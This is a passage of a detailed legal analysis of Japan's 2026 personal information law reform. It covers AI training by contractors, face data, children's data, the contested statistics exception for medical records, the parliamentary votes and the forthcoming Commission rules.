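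The government gave two reasons for excluding security failures. They range from deliberate neglect to simple mistakes, so it thought fining them all would be disproportionate. It also said that a fine based on the money a company had saved would be hard to calculate. The first reason isn't very convincing, because the conditions on due care and minor harm are already meant to filter out simple mistakes. The second is stronger, but the difficulty arises largely because the government chose to make the fine equal the gain. The study group had earlier proposed fining companies a percentage of turnover for large leaks, which would have avoided this difficulty but made the fines much heavier.

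The Communist members also objected that the list leaves out the ordinary use of personal information beyond its stated purpose and the improper collection of sensitive information. On a literal reading, the second omission may leave an AI developer that ignored the rules from the start safer from the fine than one that complied at first. Suppose two companies collect sensitive information from public web pages and use it to target advertising for paying clients. The first had published a notice and collected the information to make statistics, then changed its mind. The Commission can fine it for misusing data obtained under the exception. The second never published a notice and never came under the exception. It broke Article 20(2), which isn't on the list, so the Commission could fine it only by fitting its conduct under another item, such as obtaining information by improper means. This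 problem doesn't arise when a company hands over personal data without a notice, because that breaks Article 27(1), which is on the list.

The government's general reply was that the fine had to be a "small start" because the Act had never included such a fine. It promised to revisit the amount and the conditions in the reviews that the law requires every three years, and accepted that these reviews could also consider security failures. Starting small is a reasonable way to introduce a new power, particularly when nobody yet knows what due care means.

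According to Watanabe, the government intends to judge how the law is working partly by counting the guidance, recommendations and orders that the Commission issues and the notices that companies publish under the statistics exception. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because few orders could mean either that companies are obeying the law or that the Commission is missing violations.

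## April 2026: new limits on contractors, face data, children's data and contact details

The bill of 7 April 2026 also tightened the Act in several places. The most important change for AI concerns contractors. A company that uses an outside AI service usually sends customers' data to the provider, which may want to train its own model on that data.

### Contractors and AI services

The Act has so far controlled contractors mainly through their clients. For example, lawyers agreed that it was wrong for a call centre to use a bank's customer list to sell its own products, but the Act treated this mainly as the bank's failure to supervise the call centre. In its January policy, the Commission said that this supervision didn't always work and that some contractors had used clients' data for themselves.

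Article 30-3 therefore bars the contractor from handling personal information beyond what the job requires, unless a law provides for it or there is an emergency, such as a disaster or a threat to someone's life.

If an insurer pays an AI service to summarise letters from its customers, the service can read the letters and write the summaries, but it can't use the letters to train the general model that it sells to everyone. Watanabe lists this as a breach of Article 30-3, along with using the letters to improve the service's other products, develop new ones or find sales leads. Watanabe warns that calling a use "service improvement" does not always justify it.

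The service might try to write training into the contract. Miyake accepts that a use can be part of the job if both the contract and the actual work clearly make it so, but adds that a contractor needs another legal basis to train a general model. That seems right, given the Commission's existing view of contractors that use data for their own benefit. Tuning a model that only the insurer will use is different, since the insurer is paying for that work. Even then, the service couldn't keep the letters to test models for other clients.

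Security monitoring is harder to classify. Scanning the insurer's inputs to block an attack on its account is surely part of the service's job, but if the service keeps those inputs to train a filter that protects all its clients, much of the benefit goes to others. Article 30-3, read strictly, would forbid this, although the insurer would probably be safer with a filter trained on attacks on many companies. Miyake tells providers to separate what they do for the client from what they do for themselves. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't help much when one activity does both.

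A service that wants to train on the letters could instead get the customers' consent or try to use the statistics exception.

Article 30-3 covers only data that comes from another business or a public body, so it doesn't protect someone at home who tells a chatbot about their own illness. Miyake thinks that using the message to reply clearly accords with the person's wishes, but that using it to improve the model doesn't, so the company needs consent or another legal basis for the training.

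An employee who pastes a customer's letter into a personal chatbot account creates a problem for the employer, because the terms for personal accounts often differ from those for businesses. OpenAI, for example, may use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user switches this off. Miyake advises companies to consider a business contract instead of relying on each employee's settings.

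The new duty is weakened because breaking Article 30-3 cannot in itself lead to a fine. If the Commission treated the training as third-party provision, the insurer would have handed over data without consent, which can lead to a fine. But the fine equals what the violator received, and the insurer normally pays the AI service. A discount in return for permission to train might count as a benefit. Otherwise the Commission would probably have to rely on orders, and the AI company might keep a model improved by the training.

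### Cloud storage and contractors that only follow instructions

Many companies have avoided the contractor rules by relying on what Japanese lawyers call the "cloud exception". Under item 7-53 of the Commission's Q&A, a company that stores records with a cloud provider isn't giving them to a third party or hiring a contractor if the provider doesn't handle the personal data in them. The contract has to rule out such handling, and there must be suitable access controls. Watanabe and colleagues explain that the company doesn't have to supervise the provider but still has to keep the data secure.

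The reform keeps the exception. It suits storage providers better than AI services, which may read inputs to fix faults, analyse logs or check for misuse. In March 2024, the Commission warned that the Act's duties can apply to cloud providers that handle personal data. An AI company that promises not to train on inputs may therefore still be a contractor if its staff or software examine them for other reasons.

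Article 58-2 sets lighter rules for contractors that do not decide how to handle the data. The Commission's example is a firm that types records into a database exactly as its client instructs. Under the ordinary rules, such a firm would have most of the duties of any other business, including answering requests from people in the records, which makes little sense if it knows nothing about them.

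To qualify, the two companies must agree on the whole method of handling the data and on how the client will monitor it. Baker McKenzie says the contractor must also promise to report leaks and breaches of the contract. The Commission's rules will add further terms, and a standard confidentiality clause won't be enough. The contractor must then follow the contract. If it does, its only remaining duties will normally be to stay within the job and keep the data secure.

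Watanabe thinks a generative AI service that uses its logs to improve its model is unlikely to qualify, because it makes its own decisions about the data. A service that transcribes recordings, deletes them the same day and does not use them to improve its model has a better case. But even that service usually chooses the model and decides when to update it. Whether those choices count as deciding how to handle the data could matter a good deal to AI companies.

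Article 30-3 will also apply to contracts signed before it takes effect. If the insurer signs a five-year contract in 2026 that lets the AI service train on customers' letters, the service will have to stop that training when the article takes effect. Watanabe suggests reviewing long contracts first.

### Face data

The bill creates a category called "specified biometric personal information". It covers codes made from bodily features that a business can capture without special technology or great expense, and without the person easily noticing. In practice this mainly means facial feature data, the codes software makes from the features of someone's eyes, nose and mouth to recognise them.

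A Cabinet Order will specify which features count. Baker McKenzie mentions fingerprints as well as faces, but people usually notice when they press a finger on a scanner, so ordinary fingerprint checks seem to fall outside the definition.

The new rules on facial feature data apply if a railway station's software codes each passenger's face so that it can recognise the same person on another day. Ordinary photographs and footage used only to measure crowding are not facial feature data.

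Miyake applies the same distinction to AI training. The test is whether the software extracts features that can identify someone, not whether the product is called an image generator. The new rules probably cover a developer that uses holiday photographs to build a face recognition system, but probably not one that uses the same photographs to teach a model to draw beaches.

Watanabe and colleagues explain that faces get special treatment because people can't easily change them and a business can use them to follow someone from place to place. The law still doesn't ban collecting face data or add it to the list of sensitive personal information, so a shop generally won't need its customers' consent to use face recognition.

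Under Article 21-2, the shop will have to tell the people on camera beforehand its name, its address, its representative's name, its purpose, which bodily features it uses and how to make a request. A sign that only says "face recognition in use" won't be enough. The government plans to require signs in places such as entrances. Both houses of the Diet also asked for clear notices near the cameras, and the House of Councillors wanted them placed where the people on camera would see them.

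Signs are no use when a developer extracts faces from online videos. The law also lets a business make the details easily available in other ways, presumably including on a web page. But few people would think to look for a notice from a company they have never dealt with.

Under Article 35(7), people will be able to demand that a business stop using their face data, or stop giving it to others, without proving that the business broke the law. The exceptions include some for criminal investigations and national security. Consent also seems to limit the right, since Watanabe and colleagues note that consent given before the law takes effect can count for this purpose. An employee who agreed to face recognition at the office door may therefore find it harder to stop the use of their data than a shopper who was never asked for consent.

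In the House of Representatives, a member of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance pointed out that people who object to face recognition would have to undergo it again to have their face data deleted. A shop may have no name to search for, so the shopper would have to supply their face for the shop to compare with its records.

The government replied that the shop would handle the face only temporarily, to delete the data, and couldn't use it for anything else. This answers the legal point, but the shopper still has to trust a company they have just asked to stop. Also, if the camera codes every face at the entrance, it will make a new code when the shopper returns, and the shop can hardly make an exception for that person without keeping something to recognise them by. The right will work best where the business already knows who people are, such as an office or a gym.

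Requests will be harder to meet once a developer has trained a model on people's faces, because of the problems with unlearning. Miyake advises developers to work out in advance what they could stop at each stage, from the original images to the finished model.

Businesses won't be able to share face data under the opt-out system, which lets them provide personal data until somebody objects. They will need consent or one of the Act's other exceptions. A developer that buys face codes from a broker will have to check the broker's legal basis for selling them. The statistics exception presumably remains available, but a project to identify particular people would be unlikely to count as making statistics.

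### Children under 16

Under Article 40-2, a business handling the data of a child under 16 must generally deal with the child's legal representative, usually a parent, instead of the child. The representative will give any required consent, receive notices and make requests about the data. The Commission's guidance already expected a representative to consent for children up to somewhere between 12 and 15. The government said it chose 16 partly to draw a clearer line. It also pointed to European law and to the age at which a witness can take an oath in a Japanese civil court.

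An online service often doesn't know how old its users are. It could ask for identity documents, but then it would collect sensitive details from everyone to protect the children among them. Baker McKenzie mentions an exception for businesses with justifiable grounds for not knowing that a user is under 16. If the Commission interprets this generously, a chatbot company may be better off not asking users their age. The government said no single method of checking age would suit every service, and promised guidelines with examples.

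The bill also makes it easier to stop a business using a child's data. According to Baker McKenzie, the request won't need one of the reasons the Act normally requires, except in certain cases, such as when the child's representative consented at the time of collection. Watanabe describes the new right as a way to leave a service later, whether or not a parent agreed at the start. If Baker McKenzie's account of the exception is correct, the right will be much less useful for that. A parent who accepted a homework app's terms in April might still need one of the Act's reasons to stop it using the child's data in September.

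Businesses must also prioritize the child's best interests, taking account of age and development. Baker McKenzie calls this a best-efforts duty, so it is probably less strict than the consent rules. Watanabe expects it to guide how the Commission interprets other rules, for example when an app pressures children to spend money or keeps them online for hours. Miyake would apply it to chatbots that seem too human or encourage dependence. Miyake also advises AI companies to store children's conversations separately and to consider whether to train on them at all, even with a parent's consent.

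Members of the Diet worried that giving parents the right to consent could endanger some children. For example, if a mother has fled with her daughter from a violent father, he could agree to an app that records where the girl goes. The government answered that a parent can't consent if a court has removed or suspended their parental authority. Until then, a parent who is the legal representative can consent on the child's behalf.

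That is a clear rule for businesses, which can't judge family disputes. It works much less well for the daughter, because the danger may be greatest before any court has ruled. The best-interests duty gives the app company a reason to refuse if it knows about the violence, but it normally won't know.

Services for children won't need to get new consent for every user. Consent that a parent gave before the change will count if it meets the new standard, and in some cases the child's own earlier consent can count as the parent's.

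### Contact details and name lists

A fraudster can call a telephone number even if it has no name attached and may not identify anyone. To address this, the bill creates a new category within personally referable information for data that someone can use to reach a particular person. Article 2(8) lists addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and codes that identify a device or its user. It doesn't name cookie IDs, but Watanabe and colleagues found them among the examples in the material published with the bill.

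If a company replaces email addresses with codes but keeps a table for converting the codes back, the coded list still falls into the category.

Article 31-2 bans businesses from obtaining these details by deceit or other improper means, and from using them in a way that is likely to encourage illegal or unjust acts. The Act's rules on stated purposes, reporting leaks and answering people's requests still don't automatically apply. An ordinary advertising network can therefore continue to use cookie IDs. But a company that collects the phone numbers of people who replied to a fake lottery and sells them to fraudsters can't defend itself by arguing that the numbers don't identify anyone.

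AI makes such lists more dangerous because it can choose the targets and write the messages. Watanabe says that a system designed to find people who are psychologically vulnerable or bad at saying no could break Article 31-2. Miyake advises AI providers to watch for users who ask a chatbot to compile lists of people to contact. Developers also face a risk when they collect training data, because opening fake accounts to copy members' telephone numbers could count as improper means.

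A breach of Article 31-2 doesn't directly lead to a fine. But if the seller could easily match the numbers with names in its own files, the numbers are personal information, and the rules that carry fines may apply.

The bill also tightens the opt-out system, which many brokers use to sell lists that contain names. Under Article 27(7), a broker must check the buyer's name, address, representative and purpose before handing over any data. It must also keep a record of the purpose. These rules also apply when an AI company buys a list as training data.

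The buyer is not allowed to lie, but the penalty is too small to deter a criminal group that expects to make millions from the list. The check probably does more to restrain the broker. A broker can be fined for supplying data to someone who is likely to use it illegally, and until now it could say that it had never asked. It will no longer have that excuse if its own records show that it sold 5,000 pensioners' telephone numbers to a company with no plausible use for them.

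## May to July 2026: the dispute over medical records and the votes in parliament

In a House of Representatives committee on 12 May 2026, a member of the opposition Centrist Reform Alliance asked the government whether a hospital could hand over non-public medical histories, with names and addresses, without the patients' consent. The government confirmed that it could, as long as the recipient used them only to make statistics. Watanabe calls this the biggest dispute over the bill in either house.

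The recipient doesn't have to be a research institute, and the same conditions apply to all recipients. The government said that ministries, local governments, companies and sole traders could all receive such records, as Watanabe reports. It added that the bill set no advance limit on the kinds of personal information they could receive, and that the provider had no duty to process the data before sharing it.

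All of this was visible in the bill. The day before, Ochiai (2026), in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*, had pointed out that the sharing route covers both public and non-public information and could be widely used in medicine. But few people outside the Diet seem to have noticed. The monthly magazine FACTA, in *「個情法」改悪* (2026), complained that such an important change had gone ahead almost out of public view. The news coverage gives some support to this complaint. Jiji Press' short report on the vote of 26 May, *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law*, covers only the fine and describes it as a penalty for repeat offenders, although a first violation can lead to a fine.

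### Should hospitals remove the names first?

The Alliance's members repeatedly demanded that hospitals pseudonymise medical histories by default, deleting names and addresses before sharing them. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, refused to put this in the law. He accepted that names were easy to remove from structured data, but said that many records were unstructured and that a blanket duty would heavily burden hospitals.

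In structured data, each kind of information has its own field, so a hospital can delete the name column from a table of blood test results in minutes. Unstructured records include doctors' notes, scanned referral letters and ultrasound images with the patient's name printed in a corner. Deleting a name column doesn't remove the identifying details in these records. For example, a note might say that the patient's daughter Yuki, who teaches at the local primary school, will collect him on Friday.

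Matsumoto was right about notes and letters, but that doesn't justify letting a hospital leave the name column in a table. The Diet could have required hospitals to delete names from structured data and make a reasonable attempt to remove them from everything else.

In February 2026 a Cabinet Office panel discussed how to use AI to pseudonymise the text of medical records under a separate law on medical data. Participants suggested that doctors and privacy engineers could check the results. They also suggested that the software should replace real names with invented ones, which makes it hard for a reader to pick out any real name the software misses. But they thought it would be hard to specify how many records a hospital should test, because every hospital writes its notes differently. A large university hospital could probably test enough records, but a small clinic might never know whether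 it had.

The burden should also shrink as more of each patient's record moves into fields that a hospital can simply delete. Ochiai describes a national service through which hospitals will exchange diagnoses, test results and other standard items, and a government target of making nearly all medical records electronic by the end of 2030. Referral letters and discharge summaries will presumably still contain free text.

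The government relied on the condition that the recipient must need the data, rather than on a blanket rule. This condition makes it unlawful for a hospital to carelessly hand over names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to delete. The government promised guidelines on the details and said the Commission's rules would require recipients to be ready to delete items they turn out not to need, though the hospital would already have shared the names by then.

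The government's reading is weaker than the rule the Alliance wanted, mainly because the Commission has to show that the names were plainly unnecessary and easy to remove. Under the Alliance's rule, which called for names to be removed first, a hospital that sent names would have had to explain why. It is also unclear whether including an unnecessary name makes the whole handover unlawful or only the sharing of that name.

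A stricter rule for structured data would probably have hindered developers very little, because few models seem to need patients' names. The minister's example, the pancreatic cancer scans, didn't need them. Names could help match a patient's records from two hospitals, but the hospitals could use shared codes instead, and Watanabe doubts that the exception allows this kind of matching anyway.

Even some supporters of the bill wanted more than its text required. A member of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed separate guidelines for medicine and other fields, under which providers would tidy their data before sharing it and recipients would delete what they didn't need.

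The Commission's staff have since made the test more precise. In a paper of 1 October 2026, they wrote that a provider can't share data that carries a high risk of harm, isn't needed for making statistics and isn't technically difficult to remove. A hospital that left in a column of names because deleting it was inconvenient would presumably fail this test.

### A stricter law for the same records

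Japan already has a special law for using patients' records in research, usually called the Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act. It lets hospitals give records to government-certified businesses after notifying the patients and giving them a chance to refuse. The business anonymises or pseudonymises the records before researchers use them. Pseudonymised records keep more detail, so researchers who use them need certification too. They have to work on the records inside an approved environment and can't take them out. Participants in the Cabinet Office panel considered this restriction central.

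The Alliance's members argued that the bill would create a "reversal". A special law on a sensitive subject normally adds to the protection in the general law. Under the bill, a company without a certificate could use the general law to get records that the special law reserves for certified businesses.

Suppose a start-up wants 20,000 discharge summaries to train a model to predict how long patients will stay in hospital. Under the medical data law, it has to get government certification and work in the approved environment to use pseudonymised summaries. Under the statistics exception, it publishes a notice, signs an agreement with the hospital and receives the summaries on its own computers. The hospital doesn't have to notify patients individually, and the conditions give them no chance to refuse beforehand.

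The government replied that the two laws have different purposes. The Act covers every field, and the exception lifts the consent requirement only for making statistics. The government also rejected certification as an upfront requirement, much as it had rejected advance screening.

The purposes do differ. Researchers can use pseudonymised records to study how individual patients respond to a treatment over several years, while a developer using the exception may produce only general findings. But the start-up needs detailed records to produce those findings, and the risk to patients if the records were stolen would be the same whatever it had planned to do with them. The government's reply therefore explains why the results might need less control, but it doesn't justify less control over the records.

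The Cabinet Office panel's discussion also supports the Alliance's case. One participant warned that a generative AI model trained on pseudonymised medical text might reveal sensitive details, because models can memorise their training data. The participant thought the proposed method was acceptable if there was a check before anyone supplied the data. The exception does not require an outside body to make such a check, and the text supplied under it might still contain names.

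Companies with a choice will probably prefer the route that needs no certificate, which could leave certified businesses with less work. Certification may still be worthwhile for projects that need to follow individual patients.

The choice may change again, as Ochiai notes that the government is still discussing further legislation on medical data. A Cabinet Office study group was still working on the subject on 31 August 2026. Its interim report in January had called for a common patient identifier that would let researchers analyse data from different sources together. A new law of that kind could allow the matching that Watanabe thinks the statistics exception rules out. The Diet could also use it to restore some of the controls that the exception leaves out.

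### Doctors still have to keep secrets

A doctor could still face criminal liability even if the hospital meets every condition in the Act. Article 134 of the Penal Code punishes doctors, pharmacists and some other professionals who reveal a person's secrets without good reason. The maximum penalty is six months in prison or a fine of ¥100,000.

Members of the Alliance asked how this duty fitted with the exception. A parliamentary vice-minister from the health ministry answered that the exception would not automatically justify a breach of confidentiality. That would depend on all the circumstances, including whether the doctor had acted appropriately. Following the bill's conditions for sharing would count in the doctor's favour.

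The statistics exception lifts the Act's consent requirements, but doctors' duty of confidentiality comes from outside the Act. A doctor who reports an infectious disease because a law requires it has an obvious justification for sharing the information. The exception doesn't require doctors to share anything, so they need another justification.

Suppose one hospital deletes the names from its scans and gives them to a developer of cancer software, while another sells full psychiatric notes, with names, to a company that forecasts demand for furniture. The notices and contracts might be in order in both cases, but the doctors at the second hospital would find their actions much harder to justify. The sale would probably also fail the condition that the recipient needs the data. The duty of confidentiality may therefore have some of the same effect as the names-first rule that the government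 refused, since a hospital's lawyers will feel safer if the names are removed.

Doctors' duty of confidentiality under Article 134 isn't a complete substitute. Prosecutors can bring a case only if the victim complains, and patients who never see the notice won't know they have anything to complain about. The duty also doesn't bind the developer's engineers, who aren't doctors, so after the handover patients have to rely on the Act.

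The vice-minister's answer could also discourage good projects. A hospital can't find out in advance whether a prosecutor would accept its reasons, so a cautious one may refuse to share even scans with the names removed. According to FACTA, the Japan Medical Association, the country's main doctors' organisation, had already called the bill "extremely dangerous". If its members act on that view, developers may get far fewer records than the law allows.

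### How the parties voted

The lower house committee heard expert witnesses on 14 May and approved the bill on 21 May. The full house passed it on 26 May. The full upper house took it up on 12 June, according to a draft opinion in the Shiroi city council near Tokyo, and its committee began asking questions on 17 June. On 19 June, expert witnesses expressed opposition to the exception and concerns about it to that committee, according to *「統計特例」に懸念の声* (2026) in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The committee approved the bill on 8 July, and the full house passed it on 10 July.

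The table combines the party positions given by Watanabe, Jiji Press and Shimbun Akahata.

| Vote | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| House of Representatives committee, 21 May | Liberal Democrats, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
| House of Representatives, 26 May | Liberal Democrats, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
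| House of Councillors committee, 8 July | Liberal Democrats, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito, Communists, Okinawa Whirlwind |
| House of Councillors, 10 July | Same four parties | Same five, plus Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats |

Watanabe counts Team Mirai among the bill's supporters in the lower house, though Jiji's short report on 26 May leaves it out. The committee held a standing vote on 21 May, in which the chair judges by eye whether a majority is standing and nobody counts the votes. The House of Councillors voted on 10 July by pressing buttons, and Watanabe reports the result only as a majority.

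The Liberal Democrats governed with the Japan Innovation Party, and two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai, supported the bill. Watanabe describes all four parties as sympathetic to wider use of data but wanting proper rules and effective enforcement. The main opposition came from the same camp in both houses. The Constitutional Democrats and Komeito had formed the Centrist Reform Alliance for the lower house in January 2026, while their upper house members stayed in separate parties.

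The Alliance objected mostly to the sharing of medical records, but it supported a companion bill that lets certified companies use government data. Sanseito, a nationalist party, voted against both bills, partly because it feared that foreign companies would obtain Japanese data.

The Communists objected to the exception in principle. In the committee's final debate on 8 July, their member Mikishi Daimon said it would erode consent, the basic principle of privacy law. Daimon argued that people's right to control their own information comes from the constitutional right to privacy, so the authorities can't simply decide that consent is unnecessary.

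This argument is probably too broad. In a 2008 judgment on the national network of resident registers, the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional freedom from having personal information disclosed to others without good reason. That is narrower than a right to consent every time, and the court upheld the network. The Act has also always let businesses share data without consent in some cases, such as police inquiries. Opponents would have a much stronger argument if they said that training a commercial model isn't a good enough reason to disclose a named patient's diagnosis.

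A briefing of 13 June on the Constitutional Democrats' website, by the office of Ryo Koriyama (2026), says that earlier amendments steadily strengthened protection and warns that this one could shift the law towards data moving without people's involvement. Some local politicians wanted to go further. The draft opinion in Shiroi, dated 2 July, called for consent whenever anyone shares personal information, which would abolish even the exceptions for emergencies. It also warned that data collected for AI could leak to organised fraudsters.

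### The amendment that failed

The upper house committee rejected an amendment from the Constitutional Democrats, Komeito and Okinawa Whirlwind, a small group from the southern islands. The amendment would have removed all sensitive personal information from the statistics exception. The committee then approved the government's bill unchanged on 8 July.

The amendment would have settled the dispute over medical records in the patients' favour. Hospitals would have needed consent or an existing exception, such as the one for academic research. Retailers could still have pooled ordinary purchase records, but developers would have lost much of what the reform was meant to give them. They would still have needed consent for many of the sensitive posts their crawlers collect. Hospitals couldn't have used the new exception for the minister's example, pancreatic cancer scans, even after deleting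 the names, because the scans would generally still count as sensitive personal data.

An amendment that only required hospitals to delete names from structured records would have been harder for the government to refuse. Matsumoto had already said that removing names was easy and that unnecessary ones should be removed. The bill's supporters had a majority and might have defeated the amendment anyway, but they would have had to defend the weakest part of their position.

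### What the two houses asked for

Each committee also adopted a supplementary resolution with 14 items. The wording of the two resolutions is often identical, but the House of Councillors committee asked for more on some of the disputed points.

| Subject | House of Representatives, 21 May | House of Councillors, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Don't interpret making statistics too narrowly; the Commission should keep track of companies' notices | Interpret it appropriately; take account of what models may reveal or infer; the Commission should monitor notices and demand reports |
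| Medical data | No specific request, only proper security and supervision of contractors for sensitive information in general | Revise the medical guidelines; explain how the exception fits with confidentiality and research ethics rules; supervise the use of sensitive information as a priority |
| Profiling | Keep studying possible rules, drawing on foreign law | The same |
| Fines | Publish clear guidelines so that businesses aren't unduly discouraged | Publish clear guidelines; consider changing the amount and keep reviewing the conditions that limit the fine |

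The item on medical data changed most between May and July. The House of Councillors also asked the government to respect separate provisions in other laws. On a generous reading, this could mean companies shouldn't use the exception to get around the medical data law, but it might only mean a hospital should check which other rules apply to it.

The House of Councillors dropped the lower house's concern about fines discouraging businesses and asked the government to keep the system of fines under review. Shimbun Akahata reported that in the upper house committee on 24 June, Daimon had blamed pressure from business for weakening the fine.

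Courts can't enforce a supplementary resolution, and neither the government nor companies face a penalty for ignoring it. By custom, the minister promises to respect it, and members can later ask what the government has done in response. These resolutions matter more than usual because the law leaves so much to the Commission's rules and guidelines. In the paper of 1 October, the Commission's staff reprinted the resolutions' items on making statistics next to the questions the staff had to settle.

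Watanabe compares the House of Councillors' resolution to a finished homework list, and thinks the majority rejected putting a limit on sensitive information in the law itself and left the matter to the resolution and the Commission's rules. If the revised medical guidelines tell hospitals to remove names in all but exceptional cases, the Alliance will have got much of what it wanted. But the authorities could later relax those guidelines without a vote in the Diet, while relaxing a rule in the Act would require one.

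Some parties that opposed the bill also supported the resolutions. The Alliance co-sponsored the lower house resolution and then voted against the bill. Seven groups sponsored the upper house resolution, but only four parties had supported the bill in committee there, so the sponsors must have included some of the bill's opponents. Sponsoring a resolution was a way for opponents to get something out of a vote they were going to lose.

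### Profiling without special rules

Profiling means using data about particular people to judge them or predict what they will do. Members worried that a company could combine parents' incomes with children's school results and treat the children differently. Shimbun Akahata reported that on 17 June Daimon called for legal rules on AI that violates people's rights, instead of leaving the matter to companies. On 8 July Daimon said the bill contained no measures to stop profiling from leading to discrimination.

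That is a slight overstatement. The government had pointed to the Act's ban on improper use and had said the exception doesn't cover scoring individuals, though neither answer is a rule on profiling.

A company doesn't need the exception to profile its own customers. Suppose a chain of tutoring schools uses home addresses and late payments to predict which pupils will leave, then gives those pupils its least experienced teachers. If the chain collected the information to manage its courses, it could argue that this use is within its stated purpose and needs no consent. The parents would have trouble showing that the practice is illegal discrimination. They could call it unjust, but the Commission would have to decide whether the ban on improper use covers it.

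Neither house proposed anything on profiling beyond further study. Watanabe expects the question to come up in the next three-yearly review of the Act. The three years start when the new law takes effect, so if its main parts take effect in mid-2028, the government may not have to return to profiling until about 2031.

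## Since July 2026: the detailed rules and the timetable

The government promulgated the law on 17 July 2026, but so far only the provisions that let officials prepare the detailed rules have taken effect. Watanabe gives the dates for the rest.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Provisions on preparing Cabinet orders and rules |
| 17 January 2027 | Some of the provisions on penalties |
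| A date the Cabinet will choose, no later than 16 July 2028 | The main parts, including the statistics exception, the administrative fine, and the rules on contractors and face data |
| Another date the Cabinet will choose | Adjustments to fit other laws |

After that, the government must review the law every three years. Watanabe expects the reviews to cover profiling, collective lawsuits, incentives for privacy-enhancing technologies, and the size and scope of the fine.

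Little will change on 17 January 2027. One change is the ban on lying to a data broker about who is buying a list and why. Hirokazu Yoshida, a security specialist at the IT company CloudNative, writes in *改正個人情報保護法に備える* (2026) that official notices to people the authorities can't find will also go online from that day.

Watanabe doesn't list the broker's duty to ask about the buyer among the provisions that start early. If that duty starts with the main parts, the ban on buyers lying in their answers could take effect up to eighteen months before brokers have to ask the questions.

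### What is lawful today

The old rules on consent still apply in full, and a company can't use the statistics exception early by following its conditions voluntarily.

| Activity | Now | Once the main parts take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model on a stranger's illness that someone else mentioned on a public forum | The developer needs consent to collect it | No consent, if the project counts as making statistics and the developer publishes a notice first |
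| Giving a hospital's patient records to a commercial AI developer | The hospital needs consent or an existing exception | No consent, if both sides meet the conditions of the sharing route |
| Hiring a contractor to analyse a company's own customer data | Lawful without consent, but the company must supervise the contractor | The same, with a direct ban on the contractor going beyond the job |
| Selling personal data illegally | The Commission can't impose a fine | The Commission can take what the seller received, if the conditions for a fine are met |

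A developer that copies a patients' forum in March 2027 will have collected sensitive information without consent, even if it posts exactly the notice that the new law will require. The transitional provisions that Watanabe lists cover face data, children, orders and fines, and none would later make this collection lawful. The developer would do better to wait and copy the forum again after the new law takes effect, although it could then collect only what was still public.

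Neither the exception nor the fine applies to conduct before the change takes effect. Companies that follow the law therefore have to wait to use the exception, and violations before then won't lead to the fine.

### Who decides the details

The Diet left many of the details to lower-level rules. On 31 July the Commission took up a work plan, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律の成立を受けた個人情報保護委員会の今後の取組(案)について* (2026), which Yoshida says included a roadmap for putting the law into effect. On 26 August it followed with a draft overview of what those rules must settle, *資料1 個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026).

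Cabinet orders, Commission rules and guidelines form three levels below the Act. The Cabinet makes the orders. The Commission makes the rules, which are binding, and the guidelines, which explain how it interprets the law. The table lists some of the matters at each level.

| Level | Examples of what it will settle |
|---|---|
| Cabinet orders | The start date; which bodily features count for the rules on face data; how to calculate the fine |
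| Commission rules | Which activities count as making statistics; what a public notice must contain; what a contract must say before a contractor gets lighter duties; which leaks call for less reporting |
| Guidelines and Q&A | When a recipient really needs the data; what counts as due care; how to check a child's age |

The Commission's staff list a dozen provisions on the statistics exception that leave details to Commission rules, and none that leave any to a Cabinet order. The Commission will therefore write the details itself, without needing the Cabinet's approval.

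The test that caused the most trouble in the Diet was whether a recipient needs the data. The staff plan to explain it with examples in guidelines, which are at the bottom level. This is reasonable, because a rule could hardly list every item that every project might need. But a hospital deciding whether it may leave patients' birth dates in a file will depend on those examples, which the Commission can change more easily than a rule.

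Yoshida advises companies to work out now which contracts and internal policies they will have to change, and to leave the exact wording until the rules are ready.

### Which activities would count

The fullest account of the Commission's plans is a 53-page draft that its staff presented on 1 October 2026. It is the second in a series and covers the statistics exception, contractors and leaks. Any of its proposals could still change. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, notes that the staff put each one to the Commission as a question and in several places asked what else they should include.

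Under the draft, a project has to produce statistics or an AI model with no remaining link to particular people. The organisation also needs proper arrangements to:

- prevent anyone from using the data for another purpose;
- prevent unlawful transfers to third parties;
- keep the data secure and stop anyone from restoring the original records;
- delete data that it no longer needs.

Watanabe had expected the rules to exclude certain purposes, such as discrimination. These four requirements instead concern how well the organisation looks after the data, so two companies could train the same model on the same records and only one of them would count as making statistics under the rules.

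If the Commission puts the four requirements into the definition, poor security could indirectly lead to a fine, although it can't on its own under the new law. Suppose a hospital sells records to a developer that has no working security. On a strict reading, the developer isn't making statistics, so the exception never applied and the hospital gave personal data to a third party without consent, which can lead to a fine. The Commission may not want to go that far, and a developer shouldn't lose the exception retrospectively over one badly configured server. The rules will need to distinguish between a missing security system and an ordinary mistake.

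The conditions in the Act don't include a deadline for deleting data, so the deletion requirement fills a gap. But it isn't obvious when an AI developer no longer needs its training data. A developer that releases a new model every six months can always say it needs the records for the next one. The purpose stated in the public notice might provide a limit, because a developer that announced one model would struggle to justify keeping the data to train five models.

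The government admitted that nobody can fully verify the first requirement, that the finished model should have no link to particular people. A developer can at least document the other arrangements, and the Commission will probably find it much easier to check a deletion log than to search a model for memorised records.

According to Rijo, a footnote in the draft extends the sharing route to personal information that isn't in a searchable database, which might include a box of unsorted letters. Public bodies can already provide personal information for compiling statistics, and the staff explain that this exception will widen to cover AI development that counts as making statistics. A city could then give a developer its records of nursing care applications to train a model that forecasts how many care workers each district will need.

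### A notice that people can find

The Act requires a notice to give the names and a project description, and the Commission's rules will add other items. In July, Watanabe expected a notice to cover the source of the data, the kinds of information, any transfer to others, and whom to contact with questions.

The staff want companies to publish these details transparently and make them easy to search. Rijo reports that each data-sharing deal would have a single web page, readable by search engines, that names both parties.

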